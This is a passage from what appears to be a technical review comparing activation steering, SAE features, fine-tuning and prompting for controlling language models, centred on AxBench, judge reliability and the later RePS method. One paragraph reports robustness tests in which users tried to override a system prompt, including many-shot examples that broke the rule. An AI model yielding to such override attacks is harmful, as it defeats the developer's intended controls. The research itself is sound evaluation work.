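In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered answers with SAE features and graded them by the *AxBench* method. The judge gave several answers 0 for concept even though they matched the intended concept or came close to it. With a feature labeled "training", the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth). With one labeled "ornithology", it described Walt Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows.

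The house answer also got 0 for fluency, so it would have scored 0 anyway. The Disney answer got 1 for both instruction and fluency, so a concept grade of 2 would have given it a score of 1.2, but the judge's concept grade of 0 made its score 0. The harmonic mean makes mistakes at the bottom of the scale matter more. If an answer deserves three 2s, wrongly lowering one grade to 1 reduces its score from 2 to 1.5, and wrongly lowering that grade to 0 reduces the score to 0. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the judge might do better with a few graded examples in its prompt, since *AxBench* gives it only written instructions.

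Several research groups have checked their judges against people. They often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and a person agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 50% by guessing, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

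Agreement between people and LLM judges ranges from moderate to strong. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* reports a κ of 0.83 between human annotators and GPT-5-nano on 600 answers, which the model sorted into under-steered, successfully steered and over-steered. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), reviewers compared 320 pairs of steered and unsteered outputs without knowing which was which, and κ was 0.62. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), people and the judge decided which of two answers put more emphasis on a value, and κ was 0.51. Agreement was lower among the three people who labelled all 240 items, at about 0.4, and among different LLM judges, at 0.39. A low κ can therefore mean that the question is open to interpretation, which a better judge would not fix.

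Agreement between human raters and the judge also depends on the quality being graded. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), thirty people rated 200 requests written by a steered model playing a user. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.80 for brevity but only 0.44 for informality, on which the raters also agreed less with one another. Between no steering and the highest strength, their average rating rose from 2.23 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and the judge's rose from 1.63 to 3.39. The judge therefore tracked the effect of steering well, though its scores were lower than theirs.

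Fluency, which counts for a third of the *AxBench* grades, may be hard to grade reliably. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of diffusion models, which generate text by a different process, found that people agreed with the judge on 99% of sentiment labels and 97% of topic labels, but on only 73% of fluency grades. Agreement was 55% for the middle fluency grade and much higher for the highest and lowest grades. These figures may overstate agreement, because the annotators saw the judge's label and marked whether they agreed with it.

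Some of the other checks are small. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.70, where 1 is perfect, between GPT-4o-mini and one postgraduate student on 50 outputs. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports that its judge was 94% accurate on whether the concept was present, also compared with a single annotator.

The judge could still favor one method despite high overall agreement. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but the ranking would be wrong if the judge consistently undervalued steered answers. This is plausible because a prompted model usually names the concept outright, while a steered one may express it oddly. Jørgensen and Hansen tested for such a bias in a trial with Danish bachelor students. The students tended to give some grades more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, but the trial found no clear evidence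 that the judge favored a method. Its sample was too small to be conclusive.

*MetaSteer* raises a related concern that steering studies often use the same model to write experimental material and grade the results. Jørgensen and Hansen followed the *AxBench* procedure and used GPT-4o-mini to write the prompts for the prompting baseline, so a judge from the same family might favor wording that resembles its own. Yang and colleagues avoided this overlap by using DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the prompts and GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers.

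## AxBench: the 2025 comparison in which prompting won

Before 2025, benchmarks for steering covered only a few methods on small sets of tasks. Wu and colleagues built *AxBench* to compare prompting, fine-tuning and many kinds of steering on the same tasks, and presented it in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They used the instruction-tuned 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The benchmark has a steering test, which checks whether each method can work a concept into the model's answers, and a detection test, which checks whether a method can recognize if a text contains the concept.

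### Concepts and training data

The concepts come from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. A language model had already written a short label for each SAE feature after reading texts that activate it. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels each for layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. One label describes programming code that contains syntax errors. They treated the labels as things a developer might want and gave every method the same list.

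Each concept has 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. To make the positive examples, GPT-4o-mini first classified the concept as text, code or math. Wu and colleagues then drew random instructions of that type, and GPT-4o-mini wrote an answer to each that included the concept. The negative examples, which all concepts share, are Gemma's ordinary answers to instructions of all three types, 70% of them text. Each example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so a concept's 72 positive examples cost less than half a cent.

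With this procedure, the positive and negative examples differ in more than the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones. For a concept about code, the positive examples are all answers to coding instructions, while most of the negative ones are ordinary prose. A DiffMean vector therefore probably also captures some of the difference in authorship and subject matter.

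### The methods

For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction for each concept to go before the user's request. Jørgensen and Hansen give an example that begins by requiring Gemma to always incorporate baseball into its responses. Prompting uses none of the 144 examples.

Wu and colleagues tested three kinds of fine-tuning (full fine-tuning, LoRA and LoReFT), which learn from the example answers. The steering methods add a vector at a single layer, and differ in how they find it:

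- DiffMean takes its two means over all tokens of the example texts.
- A linear probe is a classifier. It learns a vector whose dot product with an activation is high for tokens from positive examples and low for tokens from negative ones.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the positive activations vary the most.
- Linear artificial tomography (LAT) pairs activations at random and finds the main direction of the differences.
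- The SAE method uses the decoder direction of the feature that the label came from. It needs no new examples.

### How ReFT-r1 learns its vector

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own steering method, trains one vector v that is used both to detect a concept and to make the model produce it. Each training step processes a text as follows.

First, it computes a detection value for every token i from the token's activation hᵢ:

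aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ·v)

The value is positive when the activation points in the direction of v and zero otherwise. Next, it takes the k largest values in the text and averages them. This average, m, sets the strength of the edit, and every token in the text receives the same edit:

hᵢ → hᵢ + mv

The model then predicts the example answer y from the edited activations, and the loss is

loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, with the edit) + λ Σ aᵢ

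The second sum covers only the tokens outside the top k, and λ sets its weight in the loss. Training adjusts v to lower the loss, then repeats this with the next examples.

Suppose a text has four tokens with activations (5, 3), (1, 2), (−2, 1) and (3, 0), and that v = (1, 0) and k = 2. The detection values are 5, 1, 0 and 3. The two largest average 4, so the edit adds (4, 0) to all four activations. The other two, 1 and 0, sum to 1, so they add λ to the loss.

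The first part of the loss, which fine-tuning also uses, rewards a vector that makes the example answers more likely when added to the activations. The second part discourages v from responding to most tokens, so that a high detection value indicates something specific. Neither DiffMean nor a linear probe runs the model with its vector added, so neither calculation depends on whether the vector changes the output as intended.

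After training, a developer can use v like any other steering vector and choose the strength directly instead of taking it from the detection values.

### Choosing a strength and scoring the answers

For each concept, Wu and colleagues drew 10 instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of requests for testing how well models follow instructions. They generated an answer to each instruction at 14 different strengths, for a total of 140 answers per concept, or 70,000 for one steering method in one setting. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for the concept, and the method's score for that concept was its average on the other five at that strength. Using separate instructions prevents a method from getting credit for a strength that happened to suit the five it was chosen on.

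The choice is still noisy. With only five answers per strength, changing one answer from 0 to 2 moves the average by 0.4. A method can therefore end up with a strength that performs well below the best one for its vector. Prompting avoids this problem because it has no strength to choose.

GPT-4o-mini judged each answer on the three-part score. Yang and colleagues report a check of this *AxBench* judge in which five people each rated 30 steered answers from six methods on the 9B model. The judge's scores correlated with the people's at 0.58, and the people's scores correlated with one another's at 0.57. The judge thus agreed with a typical rater about as closely as the raters agreed with one another, which was not very closely.

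### Steering results

The table gives average scores for steering.

| Method | Type | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | Fine-tuning | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Steering | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Steering | 0.239 |
| SAE | Steering | 0.165 |
| LAT | Steering | 0.127 |
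| PCA | Steering | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Steering | 0.098 |

Prompting came first with an average score of 0.894, which is less than half of the maximum. Every answer scores either 0 or at least 1, so an average below 1 gives a minimum for the share of answers that scored 0. At least 10% of the prompted answers failed completely on the concept, the instruction or fluency, compared with at least 76% for DiffMean and 83% for SAEs. Most of the steered answers in the lower half of the table therefore failed, even at the steering strength that had worked best on the other five instructions.

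The average for full fine-tuning is not comparable with the others because Wu and colleagues ran it only on the 2B model and on 20 concepts. Prompting also scored lower on that model, at about 0.71, so the gap between the two is closer to 0.04 than to the 0.22 in the table. With so few concepts, that gap could be due to chance.

LoReFT also edits activations, and it did better than LoRA. The low scores came from simple ways of computing a single vector, and other ways of editing activations can work considerably better.

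Scores for individual settings, from the leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain, vary a good deal:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting does not act at a particular layer. Its two scores for the same model differ slightly because each setting has its own 500 concepts. All three steering methods did better at the earlier of the two layers in both models, and for ReFT-r1 and DiffMean the choice of layer mattered more than the choice of model.

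Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, presumably because the larger model is better at following written instructions. ReFT-r1 did not improve. It reached 91% of prompting's score at layer 10 of the 2B model, but only 37% at layer 31 of the 9B model. The average gap of 0.35 between the two methods therefore combines a near tie on the 2B model with a large difference on the 9B model, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

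Wu and colleagues also compared the steering methods with SAEs concept by concept. In the paper's table, ReFT-r1 has a win rate of 81.8% and DiffMean 58.7%, though the running text has higher figures (88.0% and 61.6%). DiffMean's average score is about 45% higher than that of SAEs, but its win rate is not far above the 50% expected if the two were equally good, so which is better depends a lot on the concept.

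### Detecting a concept and producing it

Steering vectors did much better in the detection part of the benchmark. Wu and colleagues score a text by taking the dot product of the vector with each token's activation and keeping the highest value. They then compute the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

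Suppose three texts that contain the concept get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three texts without it get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each text from the first group with each from the second gives nine pairs. The text with the concept has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

The test includes some deliberately difficult texts without the concept. To make them, GPT-4o-mini picked ambiguous words related to the concept and wrote answers that use a different meaning. For a concept about river banks, such a text might be about a savings bank. Because the same model also wrote these negative examples, a method can't succeed just by recognizing GPT-4o-mini's style.

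DiffMean had the highest average AUROC for detecting concepts, 0.942, compared with 0.695 for SAEs. But adding the same DiffMean vector to the activations gave a steering score of only 0.239. The linear probe, which is trained specifically for detection, had the lowest steering score in the table.

One reason is that detection rewards a signal that is consistent, even if it is tiny. Suppose activations have two entries, and that the concept raises the first by 3 on average and the second by 1. The first entry varies a lot between texts for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 3, and the second hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The second entry is then a much better clue, since the concept moves it by five standard deviations and moves the first by only one. If the entries vary independently, the best linear detector divides each average difference by the variance:

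(3 / 3², 1 / 0.2²) = (0.33, 25)

This vector points almost entirely along the second entry, 71 degrees away from DiffMean's (3, 1). Steering with the detector would push the second entry far outside its usual range and barely move the first, which the concept changes most. If the later layers make little use of the second entry, the edit would have little effect, except that it might damage the text.

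Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three instruction-tuned models. They built a range of vectors between a detector of this kind and the mean difference, then used each to detect and to steer truthfulness and sentiment, holding the side effects of steering at a fixed level. The best vector for detection differed from the best vector for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and the best steering vector was closer to the mean difference. This agrees with the *AxBench* result that DiffMean steers better than a probe.

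Restricting a probe can make it better at steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measured which directions in a model's activations most influence later computation, and trained probes that could use only those. Median accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Steering improved by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, and often became about as good as with DiffMean. The ordinary probes had apparently relied partly on directions that contain information about the text but that the model hardly uses.

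The angle between the best direction for detecting a behavior and the best one for controlling it varies by behavior. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an angle close to 0 degrees for answer format and about 83 degrees for hallucination, the invention of false facts. However, the angle does not predict whether a behavior can be steered.

SAE features have a similar division. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score, for how well it matches the texts that activate it, and an output score, for its effect on what the model writes. Most features score high on at most one. A label based on the texts that activate a feature may therefore be accurate but poorly predict the effect of amplifying the feature. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept in the training examples, instead of the one with the matching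 label. The steering score was 0.157, slightly lower than with the label-matched feature.

None of this fully explains why DiffMean does so much worse than ReFT-r1. Both add a single vector at a single layer, so the form of the edit cannot be the cause. ReFT-r1 has an advantage because its training measures how the vector affects the output. DiffMean's vector also probably includes differences in author and subject matter between the positive and negative examples. Those would matter less for detection, where the vector only has to rank texts, than for steering, where the edit adds them all to every token.

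### Limits of the benchmark

Wu and colleagues concede that the automatically generated SAE labels are shallow. The labels tend to describe particular words or tokens and miss more abstract ideas, which explains part of the SAEs' poor result. If a label is wrong, amplifying the feature produces something other than the labeled concept, and the judge gives the answer 0 for concept even if the feature had a strong and consistent effect. Jørgensen and Hansen later used a different labeling procedure and brought SAE features close to LoRA's score in *AxBench*, but not to prompting's.

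The labels also limit what *AxBench* shows about the other methods. Concepts such as syntax errors in code test whether a method can insert a topic or textual feature into an unrelated answer. Developers more often want to change how a model behaves, for example to make it less sycophantic, and the benchmark provides little evidence on that.

For every method that can both detect concepts and steer, Wu and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the best detection. Detection and steering have little in common, so these settings may not be the best for steering, and the researchers acknowledge that the benchmark may underestimate what steering can do. This applies particularly to ReFT-r1, whose results depend on settings such as k and λ.

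The scores for fine-tuning may also be too low. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a rank-8 LoRA for each of 500 *AxBench* concepts on the 2B model. It tried four learning rates, which determine the size of each training step, and chose the rate for each concept by the steering scores on the other 499. The LoRAs averaged 0.914, while prompting scored about 0.7 on that model in the original benchmark. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap suggests that prompting's lead over LoRA on the smaller model was at least partly due to how Wu and colleagues had trained the LoRA.

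## Attempts to close the gap with better vectors and features

In *AxBench*, the trained ReFT-r1 vectors scored more than twice as high as DiffMean, and SAE features scored lower than both. Researchers have since looked for better ways to train vectors, better activations to compute them from, and better SAE features. The gains were often large, but steering still mostly trails prompting on models with 9 billion weights or more.

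### Training on pairs of answers

ReFT-r1 learns mainly from the fine-tuning loss. Developers of chat models usually add preference training, in which the model trains on a better and a worse answer to the same request and learns to favor the better one. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on *AxBench*, suspected that steering lagged partly because its training ignored such preferences. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* presents their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS).

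Each training example has an instruction x, an answer yᶜ that contains the concept and an ordinary answer y. *AxBench* had no ordinary answers to the instructions used for the positive examples, so Wu, Yu and colleagues generated them and obtained 72 pairs per concept.

An earlier method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), also learns from pairs, but it measures each answer's probability relative to the unsteered model. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this keeps the steered model too close to the original. An unsteered model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge while answering a programming question, which is exactly what a steering vector might have to make it do. RePS therefore compares the two answers directly, with the vector in place:

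Δ⁺ = β · log P(yᶜ | x, with the vector) / |yᶜ| − log P(y | x, with the vector) / |y|

Here |y| is the number of tokens in y. The weight β is log P(y | x) − log P(yᶜ | x) in the unsteered model, with a minimum of 1, so concept answers that are less natural for the model get more weight.

Suppose both answers have 10 tokens, and the unsteered model gives the ordinary answer a log-probability of −10 and the concept answer −12, so β = 2. With the vector, these log-probabilities become −12 and −8. Then Δ⁺ = 2 × (−0.8) + 1.2 = −0.4. If further training raises the concept answer's log-probability to −5, Δ⁺ rises to 0.2. With a weight of 1 instead of 2, the same improvement would raise Δ⁺ by half as much.

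The second half of the objective removes the vector's direction from the activation:

h → h − (ReLU(h·v) / ‖v‖²) v

If h = (5, 3) and v = (3, 1), then h·v = 18 and ‖v‖² = 10, so the edit subtracts 1.8 times v and leaves (−0.4, 1.2), which is perpendicular to v. If h·v is negative, h stays the same. With this edit in place, the ordinary answer should be the more likely one, so Δ⁻ has the same form as Δ⁺ with the two answers swapped. The loss for a pair is

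loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training lowers it by raising both differences. The vector thus has to introduce the concept when added and suppress it when removed.

Earlier researchers had varied the steering strength only after training. RePS instead draws it at random from a fixed set of values during training, which Wu, Yu and colleagues found made training much more stable. They also used this sampling with the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so the comparison between the two losses is fair in this respect.

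### What training gained

Wu, Yu and colleagues ran their experiments on the four *AxBench* settings and added two newer Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion weights, on 100 concepts. They used each loss to train a steering vector at one layer, and to train LoRA and LoReFT at rank 4 across four layers. By the parameter count given earlier, LoReFT has about 32 times as many parameters as the vector in this setup. For every combination of method and loss, they tried 72 training configurations on the Gemma 2 models and 168 on the Gemma 3 models.

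| Method and loss | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Vector, fine-tuning loss | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning loss | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
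| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning loss | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

Over the four Gemma 2 settings, the RePS vector averaged 0.720, compared with 0.543 for ReFT-r1 and 0.894 for prompting, so RePS halved the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting. But a vector trained with the ordinary fine-tuning loss averaged 0.650, so about 60% of the improvement over ReFT-r1 came without preference training. That part may have come from the random strengths and the wider search for training settings, since Wu and colleagues had chosen ReFT-r1's settings for detection, not steering.

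RePS beat the fine-tuning loss in 16 of the table's 18 comparisons, though its advantage for the vector shrank to 0.011 on the 12B model and 0.041 on the 27B model. Prompting outscored the RePS vector on those two models by 0.26 and 0.28. The vector outscored prompting in only one of the six settings, layer 10 of the 2B model. Scores on the 12B and 27B models are not directly comparable with the others, because those tests allowed answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 128 and used fewer concepts.

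The vector did surprisingly well against fine-tuning. It scored below LoRA on the 2B model, roughly tied with it at layer 31 of the 9B model and beat it in the other three settings, by about 0.26 to 0.29 with RePS. These results don't show that vectors are better in general. Wu, Yu and colleagues say that a more thorough search might raise the LoRA and LoReFT scores, and LoReFT's collapse on the 27B model suggests that training went wrong there. The rank-8 LoRAs described earlier also averaged 0.914 on the 2B model, well above any LoRA in this table.

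They also tested whether the vector could keep a concept out of the model's responses. A language model rewrote the test requests to elicit the concept, and the score used 2 − C in place of the concept grade C. Prompting scored highest in all six settings, between 1.26 and 1.45. The RePS vector, applied at negative strengths, scored between 0.83 and 1.21. In ordinary steering, it had beaten a vector trained with the fine-tuning loss in all six settings. In this test, it scored slightly lower than that vector on the 2B and 9B models and higher only on the 12B and 27B models, by 0.12 and 0.09.

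Prompting lost its lead over steering when users tried to override the system prompt. The test used 20 concepts that a script can check, much like the rules in IFEval. On the 27B model, a system prompt scored 0.275 when placed before the user's message and 0.135 when placed after it, while the RePS vector scored 0.734. On the 12B model, the corresponding scores were 0.427, 0.171 and 0.870. The prompts held up worse on the larger models, which Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute to larger models being better at following instructions, including the attacker's. In another attack on the 12B model, the input contained many example exchanges that broke the rule. The vector did much better against this attack than a system prompt placed before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after it.

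Later vectors may have caught up with prompting in some settings. Wizwand's online *concept steering* leaderboard has entries from May 2026 for a trained vector called PrOSV. It lists PrOSV ahead of prompting on the 2B model at layer 10 (0.803 to 0.698) and on a 32B model (1.102 to 1.060), but behind on the 9B model at layer 20 (0.905 to 1.079). The leaderboard doesn't describe the experiments, so these scores are weaker evidence than the RePS results. Still, they suggest that steering can outperform prompting, as the all-layer PSR models did on *AxBench*.

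### Choosing which activations to use

A steering vector that is computed rather than trained depends heavily on the activations used to compute it. To build a vector for answers full of emojis, for example, a developer could record activations while the model reads an instruction to use many emojis, an answer that contains them, or both. The developer could also keep only the last token's activation or average over all tokens. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

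Ye and colleagues steered toward 20 targets. Eleven were topics such as cats or coffee, seven were styles or moods, and the other two were refusing requests and giving readable but wrong answers. They used five ways of turning activations into a vector, including DiffMean and SAE features, but only four on Qwen, where they had no SAEs. A judge model, Qwen 2.5 14B, marked an answer as a success if it showed the target and was normal, readable text. For each choice of activations, they tried many layers and strengths and kept the best result. This makes the success rates somewhat optimistic, but it applies to every row of the table below.

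| Text the model read | Activation used | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Instruction and question | Mean of all tokens | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | Last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Instruction, question and answer | Mean of all tokens | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
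| Answer only | Last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer only | Mean of all tokens | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behavior, just before the model begins to answer, did best on average. Vectors taken from the answers alone did worst, even though the answers contain the behavior itself. Qwen was a partial exception, since averaging over the instruction, question and answer worked slightly better than using the last prompt token.

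Ye and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing activations that occur just before the model produces a behavior from those that reflect a behavior already in the text. To test this, they wrote prompts that break off just before the target. For the concept "dog", one prompt asks for a short sentence about dogs and ends with an unfinished answer, "Mornings feel easier when I see my". The activation at "my" prepares the word "dog", while an activation after "dog" mainly reflects that the word has appeared. The best vectors in all three models came from such unfinished answers, preceded by an instruction and three worked examples. In a separate test, where the model had to complete a relation between two things, activations from before the answer also steered much more reliably than those from after it.

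This could partly explain DiffMean's low score in *AxBench*. The positive examples there pair an ordinary instruction with an answer that contains the concept, and DiffMean averages over all their tokens. This method is closest to the last row of the table, although Ye and colleagues did not run their test on *AxBench*. Training might be less sensitive to this problem, because RePS and ReFT-r1 adjust the vector based on what the model writes next.

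Activations taken just before a behavior also contain unrelated information, such as the chat format and the question. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the activation the model computes from the end of the prompt alone, without the part that sets up the target. They report that this method, tail subtraction, gives better vectors than averaging the positive examples or using an ordinary contrast between positive and negative ones.

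The best vectors in this study come from a model's activations just after it reads an instruction, so they resemble the vectors that copy a prompt. The study ranks sources of activations against each other, so it doesn't show how much a better source would narrow the gap between steering and prompting. Ye and colleagues note that an earlier study of a few persona traits reached a different conclusion about which source texts work best. The advantage of using activations from just before the answer may therefore depend on the behavior.

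### Labeling SAE features with human tags

The machine-written SAE labels in *AxBench* were often shallow, and even a feature with an accurate label may have little effect on what the model writes. Jørgensen and Hansen tried to address both problems by having people write the labels and by selecting features that affect the output.

The labels came from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their posts. The forums cover subjects such as cooking, law, physics and sports, and a post about baseball might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb". Jørgensen and Hansen ran Gemma 2 9B on the posts and their comments, and calculated the share of each text's tokens on which each SAE feature was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. They then compared the predictions with the tags that users had chosen:

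match = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), with w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature identifies, FP is the number of untagged posts that it wrongly identifies as tagged, and FN is the number of tagged posts that it misses. The share of posts with the tag is π, and π₀ is a constant set to 0.001. The weight w makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. If w were 1, this would be the F1 score, a standard measure of a classifier.

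For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", then π = 0.01 and w is about 10. Suppose feature A predicts the tag for 80 tagged posts and 80 untagged ones, while feature B predicts it for 40 tagged posts and no untagged ones. With w = 1, A scores higher, 0.62 to 0.57. With w = 10, A's score falls to 0.16 while B's stays at 0.57.

A feature that makes mistakes therefore drops far down the ranking. This penalty may seem harsh, since users often omit tags for things they mention only in passing, which makes correct predictions look like mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the small π₀ helps with such posts because it favors a higher threshold, so a post counts only if the feature is active on many of its tokens.

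For each forum, they discarded tags that appeared on fewer than 50 posts and features with a very low output score, a measure from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* of a feature's effect on the model's text. They kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

### Steering with the selected features

Jørgensen and Hansen clamped the feature to a value α on every token. The SAE rebuilds an activation imperfectly, so they added the reconstruction error back, and everything except the chosen feature stayed the same. If the feature's value is f and its direction is d, the edit amounts to

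h → h + (α − f)d

Clamping a feature to 200 adds 200d if the feature was at 0 and 140d if it was at 60. *AxBench* instead adds a fixed multiple of d.

For each pair, they generated answers to 20 instructions from Alpaca-Eval at 20 strengths between 100 and 575. They used 15 of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to score it, and repeated this over many divisions of the 20. *AxBench* used only five instructions to choose the strength, so the newer procedure is less likely to settle on a poor one by chance. This matters because the range of useful strengths is narrow. In an article prompted by the poor SAE results in *AxBench*, dlouapre found that the best strength was about half the typical size of an activation at the steered layer.

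On several forums, the selected features scored about as high as LoRA had in *AxBench*, where LoRA averaged 0.615, but prompting still scored higher. The gap with prompting mostly disappeared on the concept grade alone. This suggests that many of the features produced the topic they were labeled with, and that the remaining gap was mainly in fluency and following the request. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features under their original labels and got a result close to the one in *AxBench*.

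Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from matching features to tags. The selected features also beat random ones when both kept their original labels, so the gain came partly from choosing features that steer better, not only from better labels. SAEs with fewer active features per token had no clear advantage.

### Whether SAEs outperform simple baselines

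Jørgensen and Hansen state in their title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but their results do not support this for prompting, the strongest baseline in *AxBench* and the simplest to use. They write that steering with SAEs is still not fully competitive with prompting, and call their work a partial rebuttal. The claim fits DiffMean better, which scored only 0.322 and 0.158 in the two 9B settings of *AxBench*. But those scores come from other concepts, and a fair comparison would run DiffMean on the Stack Exchange tags too.

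The same problem affects the near tie with LoRA, whose score also comes from *AxBench*. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on *AxBench*'s concepts, probably because a word like "baseball" is easier to follow than a machine-written description of a feature, and LoRA might have improved too. The tags also favor SAEs more directly, because the procedure keeps only tags with a good feature. *AxBench* instead drew its concepts from randomly sampled features, including some that hardly steer. A developer who starts with a behavior in mind has no guarantee that the SAE contains a feature for it.

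Jørgensen and Hansen considered whether the judge just understands the tags better, which would raise every method's scores. They argue that this can't explain why the gap between the concept grades of SAE steering and prompting narrowed. This is a reasonable argument that the features improved, but it doesn't show how they would compare with LoRA on the same tags.

Jørgensen and Hansen also give a questionable account of the original experiment. They say *AxBench* used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write in *AxBench* that they chose the strength separately for every concept, and Wu, Yu and colleagues describe the same procedure in the RePS experiments. If these descriptions are accurate, tuning the strength per feature was not a correction to the original method, and the improvement must come from other changes, such as the features, the labels, the clamping or the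 larger number of instructions for choosing the strength.

The result is also limited to one model. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their procedure by hand on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B and seven of the forums, and held out layer 17 and the other four forums for testing. They could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well using a different collection of SAEs. Llama was also the hardest of the three models to steer in most of the conditions Ye and colleagues tested, so the SAEs may be only part of the reason.

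Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for products. They describe it as controlled damage to a model that can already follow prompts. They see it as mainly useful for research, where researchers can check a feature's label by amplifying the feature and watching the output.

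## Baselines, tuning and reporting in steering studies

Jørgensen and Hansen got better results from SAE features partly by changing how they chose and tested them. Choices like these can favor steering or prompting before anyone runs a model. Researchers decide which prompt to compare steering against, how many settings to try for each method, which questions to use when choosing among those settings, and which behaviors to report.

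### The prompt that steering has to beat

Some studies don't include prompting as a baseline. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of steering vector with the unsteered model on eight behaviors. One was contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, Llama 2 7B Chat chose the answer that the steering aimed for 58% of the time without steering and 84% with a CAA vector. The vector clearly had an effect, but a sentence in the system prompt might have had a larger one.

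Five studies from 2023 and 2024 differed in what they compared steering with:

| Study | Prompt baseline | Fine-tuning baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues (2023) | System prompts | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Hendel and colleagues (2023) | Few-shot prompts | None |
| Todd and colleagues (2023) | Ten-example prompts | None |
| Brumley and colleagues (2024) | None (model without examples) | None |
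| Pres and colleagues (2024) | None (unsteered model) | None |

Among the studies discussed here, only Panickssery and colleagues compared steering with both prompting and fine-tuning. Hendel, Todd and their colleagues extracted their vectors from few-shot prompts, so the prompt was more a target to match than a competing method. The two 2024 studies re-tested existing vectors to see whether they worked at all. Pres and colleagues ask for an "informative baseline", by which they mean the model without steering.

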